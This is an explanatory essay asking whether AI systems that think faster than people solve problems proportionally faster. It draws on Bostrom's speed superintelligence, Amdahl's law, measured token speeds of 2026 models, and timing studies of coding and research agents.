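# Does Faster Thinking Solve Problems Proportionally Faster? The Speed Advantage of AI over Humans

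## The claim that a faster mind solves problems proportionally faster

A speed superintelligence is a hypothetical system that can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarized in the EA Forum entry *Speed superintelligence*. His simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a brain that is detailed enough to think as the original does and runs on fast hardware. In a passage quoted in the blogger Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would complete a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

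These figures come from multiplying working time by the speedup. At 10,000 times human speed, a four-hour afternoon is equivalent to 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without sleep, which is roughly how long a doctorate takes. At a million times human speed, an eight-hour working day is equivalent to a little over nine hundred years. The calculation works if a thesis consists of thinking, including reading and writing, and nothing in it depends on slower outside processes, such as laboratory work or a supervisor's review of a chapter. Whether this calculation is valid is disputed. A mind running 50 times faster than a person might solve problems 50 times faster, or it might gain much less because thinking is only part of solving them.

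Bostrom's next example suggests the difficulty. A friend of the 10,000-fold mind drops a teacup. Bostrom estimates that the mind would watch it fall for several hours, though a one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which the mind would experience as roughly an hour and a quarter. In that time it could order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. But if the shop delivers the new cup the next day, the mind waits the equivalent of 27 years for it.

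### Speed, number and quality

Speed is one of three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book, along with collective and quality. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes the collective form as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the quality form as at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

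The same guide uses an internet search to show the difference between adding speed and adding people. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact online in a tenth of the time, provided that web pages also load ten times faster, a condition the guide does not mention. Ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they find a clever way to divide the search. A system can also have many members but very little speed. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gives the example of the scientific community, which can do many things that no single person can, but nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

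The quality of thought is also separate from its speed. The computer scientist Walsh (2016), adapting an idea of the novelist Vernor Vinge, remarks in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) stipulates in *The Singularity* that a gain in speed, with no other relevant change, is not a gain in intelligence.

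The example of the fast dog is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that speed alone produces genius. It is a weaker objection to the claim about proportional gains, because that claim assumes a fixed quality of thought and concerns problems that the mind could solve at ordinary speed if it had long enough. Speed and quality are hard to separate cleanly, however. Hutter points out that many AI programs are "anytime" algorithms, which return better answers when given more computation. If a client wants an answer within the hour, and one adviser can do fifty hours of thinking in that time, the client will probably consider that adviser cleverer.

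### The vocabulary of speed

The speed-up factor, s, is how many times faster than a person a system completes the same thinking at the same quality. It is a ratio of serial speeds, where serial speed is how quickly one thinker completes steps that must be done one after another. Long division is serial because each digit of the answer depends on the remainder from the digit before, so a second person would not speed it up.

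Throughput is the total thinking that all copies of a system do per hour, however slow each copy is. Fifty examiners who each take six minutes to mark a script can mark 500 scripts an hour, but each script still takes six minutes.

Wall-clock time is time as a clock in the outside world measures it. A loaf that needs forty minutes in the oven takes forty minutes of wall-clock time, however fast the person or AI waiting for it thinks. Subjective time is how long a person would need to do the same thinking as a fast mind. For a mind with s = 50, one wall-clock hour contains fifty subjective hours. Time to solution is the wall-clock time from starting a problem to solving it.

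External wait is time the thinker spends waiting for something else, such as a program, an experiment, or a reply to an email. Hutter describes a worker whose colleagues respond very slowly. Speeding up the colleagues would improve the worker's throughput, and to the worker it would feel the same as being slowed down. Conversely, if the worker speeds up fifty-fold and the colleagues do not, a reply that used to take an hour takes fifty subjective hours, and the worker has no more information than before to think about in the meantime.

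### Three readings of "proportional"

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) distinguishes several ways that faster computation can be valuable. A faster process produces more results in a given interval. It can deliver a result before some other event, such as a diagnosis before a disease turns serious. It can also make possible something that would otherwise take too long. For example, a weather forecast that would be worthless if it took years to compute becomes useful when it takes a few hours.

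"Proportional gains" can also mean several things. On the time reading, a mind with speed-up factor s solves a given problem in 1/s of the time. On the output reading, it solves s times as many problems per year. On the difficulty reading, it solves problems s times as hard in the same time. People switch between these readings, although they are not equivalent.

Breaking a cipher shows the difference between solving a problem faster and solving a harder one. Someone is trying to find a four-digit key, and the only method is to test keys mentally, one per second. Testing all 10,000 keys takes 10,000 seconds, or about two hours and 47 minutes. A mind with s = 50 does the same work in 200 seconds, so the time reading holds exactly. In the original two hours and 47 minutes, the faster mind can test 500,000 keys, which is enough for any five-digit key (100,000 possibilities) but covers only half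 of the six-digit ones. If key length measures how hard the cipher is, the difficulty reading fails badly, because a mind fifty times faster can only be sure of finding a key one digit longer.

If difficulty means the hours of thought a problem requires, then by definition a mind 50 times faster can solve a problem 50 times as hard in the same time. Saying that a faster mind solves proportionally harder problems then adds nothing to saying that it solves the same problems in proportionally less time. The two claims differ only when difficulty, or the worth of the result, is measured on a scale independent of thinking time, such as the number of digits in a key, the accuracy of a forecast, or the strength of a chess player.

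Walsh makes the general point with computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. For some problems the work grows so steeply that even exponential improvement in computers cannot keep up, and for undecidable problems no amount of speed is enough. He also concedes the standard reply that these results mostly concern the worst case and that much of AI consists of finding shortcuts that work in practice. Sandberg's example is the logic problem 3-SAT, which should have no efficient general solution, though engineers use heuristic solvers for it in circuit design. A mind with fifty times as long to think might likewise spend some of that time looking for a weakness in the cipher, and could then gain far more than one digit. A faster mind may therefore gain less or more than proportionally in the difficulty of the problems it can solve.

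Extra thought sometimes brings no improvement. Hutter observes that noughts and crosses has an optimal strategy, and that no player can behave more intelligently than one who follows it. Chess has an optimal strategy too, but no feasible computer can work it out in full, so more speed can still make a better chess player.

A faster mind can gain more in output than in time to solution, because it can work on other problems while it waits on one. If a problem requires a week of round-the-clock thinking and then a week for a laboratory to process a sample, a person needs two weeks to solve it. A mind with s = 50 finishes the thinking in about three hours and 22 minutes but still waits a week for the laboratory, so its time to solution falls by slightly less than half. During that week, it can do the thinking for 49 more such problems. If the laboratory has room for all the samples, the mind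 solves fifty problems a week. The claim of proportional speedup then holds for output but not for time to solution, which is what someone whose own illness is one of the fifty problems will mostly care about. Fifty ordinary minds working in parallel would produce the same number of thoughts.

### The argument in premises

Chalmers recommends putting speculative arguments into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise to deny and what the denial costs. For the time reading, the argument goes like this:

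1. The system does the thinking that a person would do on the problem, at equal quality, s times faster.
2. Thinking takes up nearly all of the person's time to solution.
3. The system can avoid whatever is not thinking, or speed it up as well.

Therefore the system solves the problem in about 1/s of the time.

Premise 1 depends partly on how speed is measured. Language models already produce text faster than anyone can type, but the premise compares speeds at equal quality. If a system has to throw away half of what it writes, its s is lower than its output speed suggests.

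The argument would not need premise 3 if solving a problem were all thinking, or premise 2 if everything else sped up by the same factor as thought. Real problems fall somewhere between, and the share of thinking needed to count as "nearly all" in premise 2 rises with s. Suppose a problem takes a person 100 hours, one of which is an external wait. At s = 50, the 99 hours of thinking shrink to about two and the wait stays at one, so the system finishes in about three hours, a gain of roughly 33 times. At s = 10,000, the thinking takes about 36 seconds, so the wait, which was only 1% of the person's time, is almost the whole job and limits the gain to about 99 times. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the general formula.

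At high speeds, the argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which is also the premise that sceptics such as the technology writer Kevin Kelly dispute most strongly. They object that faster thinking does not make experiments run faster. The premise is not absurd, because a thinker may replace an experiment with a calculation, run several experiments at once, or find a route to the answer that requires none. How far this goes varies a great deal, even within one trade. Sandberg gives the example of finding faults in software. Running a program faster also exposes its internal faults faster. But a fault that appears only when the program interacts with its users or its environment may take a long time to emerge, however fast the program runs, because the users or the environment set the pace. More testers can shorten that wait, but a faster programmer can do little about it.

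The difficulty reading needs one more premise:

4. Results grow in proportion to thinking time.

The cipher shows that someone can reject premise 4 and accept the conclusion above without contradiction. In arguing for diminishing returns, Walsh imagines a self-improving system in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before, and notes that it never more than doubles its intelligence. Similarly, if each hour of thought adds half as much as the previous hour, unlimited thinking achieves only twice as much as the first hour, and it makes very little difference whether s is 50 or a million. Few real problems can have returns that diminish this quickly, but premise 4 needs evidence from each field, which the speed of a computer does not provide.

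### Why forecasters care

Estimates of how fast technology would advance after human-level AI depend on these premises, often without stating them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says one advantage of AI researchers is that they could work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes, or spend the equivalent of a million years learning a field of mathematics that is five years old. It attributes this to AI systems running both faster than brains and in parallel. Fitting a million years of study into five years requires a 200,000-fold advantage, which a thousand copies running at 200 times human speed could provide if what they learn can be pooled. Only serial speed can provide consecutive lifetimes. At s = 50, one mind would take about 19 months to live through an eighty-year life, and 1,600 years to live through a thousand of them.

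AI researchers are divided on how fast technology would advance after human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey, asked them about the argument that a feedback loop could then make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In all three rounds since 2016, the typical answer gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's account, in which the growth of a system's intelligence equals optimization power (the design effort going into it) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly it resists improvement). AI systems that do research faster raise optimization power only to the extent that their speed produces more finished design work.

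The assumption is clearest in an argument that Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996, which he has since disowned. In it, computing speed doubles every two years until AI systems of human level take over the design of processors, and then it doubles every two *subjective* years of their work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers notes that physics would stop it somewhere. But every step also relies on the time reading, since it assumes that a designer who thinks twice as fast finishes the next processor in half the time. If each new processor also spent three months in a factory, and no designer could shorten this, the intervals would be 27 months, 15, 9, 6, and so on down towards three,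 and the series would no longer fit into any finite time. Speed would still eventually double about every three months, nine times as often as at the start.

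## How much faster than people AI systems think

### Neurons and transistors

The argument for a very large speed-up usually starts by comparing neurons with transistors. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second. The transistors in a computer chip switch billions of times a second. At two billion, a transistor switches about ten million times as fast as a neuron fires.

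*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the speeds of chips and neurons. Because one switch of a transistor does far less than one firing of a neuron, the page assumes that a chip needs 1,000 sequential operations to do the work of one firing. It also assumes that the fastest neurons fire 100 times a second. A chip that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million firings a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate. Yudkowsky and Soares say this figure illustrates what physics allows and is not a forecast. The 1,000 operations cover only the signal that a neuron passes on, not the computation that determines whether it fires, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that computation took well over 1,000 sequential steps.

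The AI researcher Ege Erdil objects in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that nothing useful happens in one tick of a chip's clock. Most language models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, whose clocks tick about once a nanosecond. Fetching a number from the memory nearest to the GPU's circuits takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 or more. A neural network's basic operation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even the smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large model needs roughly 200 of these longer multiplications in a row to produce one token, a unit of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. It therefore takes about 20 milliseconds to produce each token,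 or 50 tokens a second.

Much of the gap between a billion ticks and 50 tokens arises because a chip uses the same circuits over and over, whereas a brain has separate hardware for every connection, and all of it can work at once. In a reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on such chips wrote that Nvidia's H100 has the equivalent of about 560,000 multiplying units. To run a model with 175 billion weights, the numbers it learned in training, each unit must therefore do about 310,000 multiplications per token. The engineer proposed building one unit for every weight, which would take 310,000 times as much silicon and might run one to two million times as fast as a brain. Another participant called the idea speculative because signals would need time to cross so much hardware, and each layer of the model would still have to wait for the one before. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore an estimate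 for a kind of machine that nobody has built, and it gives little guidance on the speed of existing machines.

### How a language model produces a token

*LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains that a language model writes one token at a time, with each new token depending on all the earlier ones. But according to *How fast can an LLM go?*, a model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so it can read a long document much faster than it could write one. Writing therefore limits its serial speed, and most leading models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer.

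Each token requires a forward pass through all the layers of the model, perhaps a hundred of them. The layers must run in order because each one uses the previous layer's result. In each layer, the chip multiplies a list of numbers by tables of weights. It has to read those weights from memory first, which is often the slow part.

In *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt considers a small network with 16 layers. Each layer has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, and together the weights fill half a gigabyte. On an A100 GPU, reading the weights takes about 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

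An operator can use the idle arithmetic units by serving many users together. If the chip processes 256 inputs at once, it reads the weights only once. Memory traffic takes about 350 microseconds and the arithmetic about 400, and because the two overlap, the whole pass takes about 400. Each user waits a fifth longer than if served alone, while throughput rises about 210-fold. With 512 inputs, the arithmetic would take about 800 microseconds, so each user would get half the speed and total output would not increase. The speed a customer sees is therefore partly a commercial choice by the provider.

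A provider can also generate each user's tokens faster, at a higher cost, by splitting every table of weights across several chips. In Steinhardt's example, four chips cut the time per layer from 25 microseconds to about 6. He estimated that a cluster of 512 to 2,048 A100s could run a large model's 160 successive multiplications in about 0.7 milliseconds, or roughly 1,400 tokens a second. Erdil's figure of 50 was much lower because he assumed that each multiplication takes 100 microseconds, while Steinhardt assumed four or five. Steinhardt also found that an operator who accepts chips working at 1/k of their capacity can run the model k² times faster, until fixed delays limit the speed.

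For comparison, Steinhardt notes that a person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word. A neuron that fires 100 times a second fires 25 times in that time, so firing rates measure the speed of human thought no better than clock rates measure the speed of a model's.

Fixed delays greatly limit how fast models run in practice. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* divides the time for a forward pass into arithmetic, memory reads, data transfer between chips, and delays that occur however little data the chips exchange. When several chips share a layer, they must combine their results before the next layer can begin. On a standard Nvidia machine with H100 chips, one common way to combine them takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. A model with 100 layers and two such exchanges per layer would spend 6 milliseconds per token on these delays alone, keeping it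 below about 170 tokens a second. Epoch AI calculates that without these delays, operators could quadruple the speed each time they doubled the cost per token.

Engineers can partly get around this with speculative decoding. A small, quick model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI finds that this can double the speed of a large model without raising its cost or lowering its quality.

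### Output speeds in late 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures the speed of commercial AI models. In the October 30, 2026 edition of its *LLM Leaderboard*, the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generated about 55 to 100 tokens a second. Smaller models were often faster. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, reached 234 tokens a second at the highest setting for effort, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers.

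Customers can pay for more speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, with a service target of more than 80 tokens a second. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are also available at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for a higher price per token, with no change to the model or its quality.

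Specialised chips increase the speed much further. The chipmaker Cerebras makes processors from whole silicon wafers and stores the model's weights on the wafer, close to the arithmetic circuits, which shortens the memory reads that slow down GPUs. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), published on August 13, announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on these processors at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras (2026) stresses that this service uses the same model. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting a high speed, and the figure is a maximum, so replies may be slower.

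Independent evidence comes from Kimi K2.6, a large model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 23 times the speed of the median provider of the same model and 6.7 times that of the fastest provider using GPUs. A customer could therefore make the model think more than twenty times faster by switching providers. The limit of 50 tokens a second, a reasonable estimate for GPUs in early 2024, is a poor guide to what is possible now.

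### From tokens to human speed

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or about 3.3 tokens a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second writes about 30 times as fast as people speak.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh effort) | 63 | 19 | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | 79 | 24 | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 |
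| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 83 | 25 | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | 97 | 29 | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 225 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 294 | VentureBeat, May 2026 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 499 | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 |

A model can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a person who works about 40. At 100 tokens a second, it would produce about 126 times as many words in a week as someone who talked through every working hour. The extra hours do not make the model think faster, so they shorten a project that would take a person months but don't help with a question that would take an hour.

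The result also depends on which human activity the model is compared with. A person who reads a word in 250 milliseconds reads about 5.3 tokens a second, so the same model is only about 19 times as fast as a person reading. A quick typist manages about one word a second, which makes the model 75 times as fast as a person typing. In the discussion below Erdil's post, one participant points out that computers are ten billion or more times as fast as people at multiplying 32-bit numbers, but only about twenty times as fast at producing text.

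Erdil's more basic reason to distrust the conversion is that a model's token and a person's token may not represent equal amounts of thought. He cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one H100. A leading model in 2024 used between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token. By that count, a brain could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, but a person speaks at about three, so each token of human speech would use 300 to 3,000 times as much computation as a token from the model. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity contributes to what a person is saying, or whether software could get the same result with much less computation.

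Erdil concludes that total computation is a better basis for comparison than the delay per token, and that models in early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But total computation measures throughput, while premise 1 is about serial speed.

### Tokens that a person would not need

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens about something that a person would see at once. In Artificial Analysis's October measurements, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting wrote 97 tokens a second, but it reasoned for 644 seconds before starting its answer. The answer, about 500 tokens or 375 words, took another five seconds. A person who already knew what to say could have spoken it in two and a half minutes. At the low setting, the same model finished in 11 seconds, so the total time differed about sixtyfold between the two settings, while the output speed differed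 by about a fifth.

The same thing happens on longer tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates the time per task by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its output speed, including the wait before the first token. It lists GPT-6 Astra at 19.2 minutes per task at maximum effort and 45 tokens a second, so the model must write about 52,000 tokens, or 39,000 words. A person would need more than four hours to say that many words aloud. If an expert would also need four hours for the task, the comparison with speech is about right and s is about 13. If the expert would need only twenty minutes, s is about 1. At the next lower effort setting, the model's time falls to 9.4 minutes with almost the same output speed.

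Comparing output speeds also tends to favour weak models. Epoch AI finds that, for models that use all their weights on every token, speed falls roughly with the square root of size, so a model with 100 times as many weights would run at about a tenth of the speed. Faster memory only partly makes up for this. Speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth would only double the speed. In the October measurements, Claude Haiku 5.5 was more than twice as fast as Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort but scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's index of test results, against 58 for Opus. K2 Horizon 375B was faster still, at 681 tokens a second, and scored 18. Because s compares thinking of equal quality, a small model's speed is relevant only to problems it can solve.

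Future systems could be much faster without being worse. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, argues that the technology of 2025 was still far from any physical limit. A model on Cerebras hardware completed one programming task in 1.5 seconds, and the essay's guess is that a combination of improvements could cut this to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold gain. Some of these improvements involve only hardware, such as higher clock speeds or chips with one model's weights built permanently into the circuits. Others change the model, by removing parts of it or training a smaller one to imitate it. The hardware changes would raise s directly, but the model changes would do so only if the resulting model still solved equally hard problems, which would need testing.

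### Timing the same task

A better way to measure s is to give a person and an AI system the same task, hold both to the same standard, and divide the person's time by the system's. Wasted tokens lower this ratio, and there is no need to decide how much thought a token contains.

The value of s can be less than one. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. A participant in the discussion of Erdil's post recalls that chess programs on ordinary computers could also match the best humans then, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think. These programs calculated far more positions per second than any grandmaster, but their s for chess at that level was still well below one. Chess programs later became both stronger and faster than any person as hardware and software improved, so the value of s for a task depends on the date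 and the machine.

Developers more often compare a new model's speed with that of their earlier models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. The company also claims that Astra can do many time-consuming everyday tasks "faster than you can". The drop from 75 minutes to 40 does not support that claim by itself, because it does not show how long a person would take. If a practised user needed two hours per task, s would be 3, but if the user needed ten minutes, s would be a quarter. These timings can also include time spent waiting for things outside the model.

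Failures change the comparison too. Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. If someone could spot each failure immediately and start again, and every new attempt had the same chance of success, Astra would need about 55 minutes per completed task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 114. In reality, a model often fails at the same task repeatedly, and s is undefined for a task the model never completes, however quickly it writes.

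The time per task varies widely between current models. In Artificial Analysis's edition of November 16, 2026, GPT-6 Luna at low effort needed 0.6 minutes per task. A week later, the highest-scoring model on its leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, took 41.5 minutes, about 70 times as long. The faster model is the better choice for simple questions, but hard ones may require the slower model.

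Changes in a model's speed are easier to establish than its speed relative to a person's. When the same model writes the same tokens 14 times faster, the thinking part of any task takes a fourteenth of the time, regardless of how much human thinking a token corresponds to. If GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed takes as long as a person to think through a problem, its s on the Ultrafast service would be up to 14. If the model starts out three times slower than the person, s would be at most about 4.7, and if it starts out ten times faster, s would be up to 140.

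## Why steps that do not speed up limit the whole

A model with a speed-up factor of 140 finishes a task 140 times sooner only if the task is all thinking. Premise 2 of the argument for proportional gains is that thinking takes up nearly all of the time a person needs to solve a problem. Software work offers good evidence on this because coding tools record when each step begins and ends.

### Amdahl's law

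Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, with nine hours of thinking and one hour of waiting for programs to run. A system with s = 10 does the thinking in 54 minutes but still waits the full hour. It finishes in 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast as the person. At s = 1,000, the thinking takes about 32 seconds, and the system is 9.9 times as fast. However large s is, the system stays less than 10 times as fast, because it still has to wait the hour.

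The same reasoning works for any task. Let p be the thinking share, the fraction of the original time that goes on thinking. If thinking speeds up by a factor of s, that part shrinks to p/s of the original time and the rest stays at 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches its cap, 1 / (1 − p). Much of the benefit comes from the first increases in speed. In the ten-hour task, s = 9 gives half of the maximum gain, because thinking and waiting then take an hour each. Any further increase in speed can remove at most the remaining hour of thinking.

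In 1967, Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a machine can shorten only part of a program's work, because the rest has to happen in sequence. Similarly, a faster mind spends less time thinking, but not less time running tests or waiting for a colleague.

When p is close to 1, a small error in p changes the maximum speedup a lot. If waiting makes up 2% of a task, the maximum is 50 times, but at 4% it is 25 times.

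### How AI agents spend their time

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about what to do, calls a tool such as a test program or a web search, reads the result and reasons again. It usually does nothing while the tool runs, so a log of the loop shows how much time it spent generating text and how much it spent waiting for tools. If p is the share of time spent generating text, the cap on the agent's speedup is 1/(1 − p), which it would reach if generation became instant.

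*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in their daily work. The logs cover 4,265 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026. From a developer's request until the agent finished, generation took 41% of the time and tools took about 60%, with a slight overlap. Instant generation would therefore make these agents only about 1.7 times as fast. A 14-fold increase in generation speed, the most that OpenAI advertises for its Ultrafast service, would already make them 1.6 times as fast.

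These percentages describe total hours. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. In at least half of the requests, tools took 0.3 seconds or less, while the median generation time was 29 seconds. A developer who asks a quick question would therefore notice a faster model much more than the figure of 1.7 suggests, while one who asks the agent to run a long experiment would hardly notice it.

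The model's speed matters much less over whole sessions, which include the time between one reply and the next request. Waiting for the human took 92% of the time, tools 5% and generation 3%, so instant generation would make a session only about 3% faster. But much of the human's time was not work, because some developers left sessions open for days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each gap at one hour, the human share fell to 64% and generation rose to 14.5%, so instant generation would make a session about 17% faster. With that cap, an agent that never had to wait for a person would finish 2.8 times as fast without generating text any faster. Greater independence could therefore save more time than faster thinking, if the agent could work out the next request for itself.

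On scientific tasks, agents split their time between generation and tools in similar proportions. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents five to twenty minutes to solve problems in astronomy and genomics. The agents had to choose among published specialist models, write code to run them and submit an answer. Tools took 54–73% of the time, depending on the agent's language model.

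Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, timed agents on software engineering tasks and found that reasoning took 40–45% of the total time. Tools took 13–24%, and most of the rest went on starting up the isolated environment in which each agent worked.

Other studies found that thinking took a much larger share of the time. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that generation took 71–98% of the time on five sets of test tasks. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that tools took 16–37% of the time on searching, browsing and database tasks, which leaves 63–84% for the model. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed two agents that operate desktop programs by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. Taking the screenshots and carrying out the actions took only 1–3% of the time.

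| Study | Tasks | Models | Sample | Thinking share | Cap on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, single requests | Everyday programming | 23 models in Claude Code and Codex | 43 developers, 4,265 sessions | 41% | 1.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues, whole sessions | Everyday programming | The same | The same | 3% | 1.03 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Astronomy and genomics | Three Qwen3.5 models, Step-3.7-Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,920–2,880 runs per model | 27–46% | 1.4–1.9 |
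| Zheng and colleagues | Software engineering | Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7-Flash | 144 runs | 40–45% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Data analysis, web research, programming | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | Five benchmarks | 71–98% | 3.4–50 |
| Bai and colleagues | Web search, browsing, databases | Mainly Qwen3-32B | Three benchmarks | 63–84% | 2.7–6.3 |
| Abhyankar and colleagues | Operating desktop programs | GPT-4.1 and o3, with small vision models | 39 tasks | 97–99% | 30–94 |

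### Why the shares differ so much

The share of time that tools take depends partly on the speed of the model. Yuan and colleagues ran mid-sized models on a server with two GPUs. In the tests for which they give a speed, each request received about 30 to 34 tokens a second before the server became overloaded. The models in Wiedmann and colleagues' study generated 70 to 127 tokens a second. On the programming tasks in Yuan's study, tools took up to 17.7% of the time. If the same agents had generated text 14 times faster, tools would have taken up to about 75%. Bai and colleagues point out that, in general, waiting for tools takes up a larger share of the remaining time as models get faster.

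The desktop agents spent such a high share of their time thinking because they thought so slowly. One of them needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues say a person with basic computer skills should manage in under 30 seconds. The cap on its speedup is high because it starts out so much slower than a person. These agents used models from 2025, so their timings are a poor guide to those of current agents.

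The share of time spent on tools also depends on the task. In Yuan's study, answering questions about data required short commands, and tools took only 2–4% of the time. On GAIA, a set of research questions that often require web pages, tools took as much as 29%. The developers in Zhu's study often had the agent run commands that took a long time to finish. In the Codex logs, the tool that mainly waits for a running command accounted for 315 of the 418 hours that Zhu and colleagues could time in detail.

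Studies also differ in what they count as part of a task. Without the start-up, tools in Zheng and colleagues' study take an average of 20% of the time with one model and 35% with the other, and the cap on the overall speed-up rises from under 2 to about 5 and 3 respectively. Several studies also count the time a second agent spends on work handed to it as tool time, although much of that time is thinking, which a faster model would shorten. On GAIA, such calls averaged between five and fifteen minutes in three of Yuan's four set-ups, so the cap of 3.4 is probably too low.

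None of these caps is measured relative to a person's speed. An agent that thinks faster than a person already has part of the possible gain, so thinking takes up a smaller share of its time. Suppose that the agents in Zhu's study think ten times as fast as their users, and that a person would run the same tools for just as long. Thinking takes up 41% of the agents' time within requests, so it would take up 87% of the person's. The agents would already be 4.7 times as fast as the person overall, and instant thinking would raise this to about 8. A mind with s = 50 would be about 7 times as fast. Thinking could therefore take up most of a programmer's time, as premise 2 requires, and a fifty-fold increase in thinking speed would still make the programmer far less than fifty times as fast overall.

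### What the law assumes

Amdahl's law assumes that the fast thinker goes through the same steps as the slow one, that each wait stays the same length, and that no thinking happens during a wait. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and the fast thinker does not always benefit when one is.

A faster model may take different steps. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen model generated text 1.8 times as fast as the largest but took only 18% more steps a minute. When the agents had twenty minutes, the median run took 36 steps with the small model and 24 with the large one. The small model is also less capable, so speed alone may not explain the extra steps. Still, the difference shows why it is risky to calculate a gain by combining one model's output speed with the steps another model took. A faster thinker can also take fewer steps, if it reasons carefully enough to skip a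 test that a slower one would run.

Waits can also get shorter. Tests and compilers run on computers, so engineers can often speed them up with better software or more machines, which they cannot do with a cell culture. Some waits are overhead. In Zheng's study, preparing files for the isolated environment took most of the start-up time, and an operator could do that in advance. In Zhu's Codex logs, 19% of the tool time passed outside the tools, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of it was spent waiting for permission to run a command. If everything except thinking becomes r times faster, the cap rises to r / (1 − p). Doubling the speed of the tools would raise the cap on Zhu's requests from 1.7 to 3.4. This is an example of premise 3, and the gain comes from faster tools, whoever improves them.

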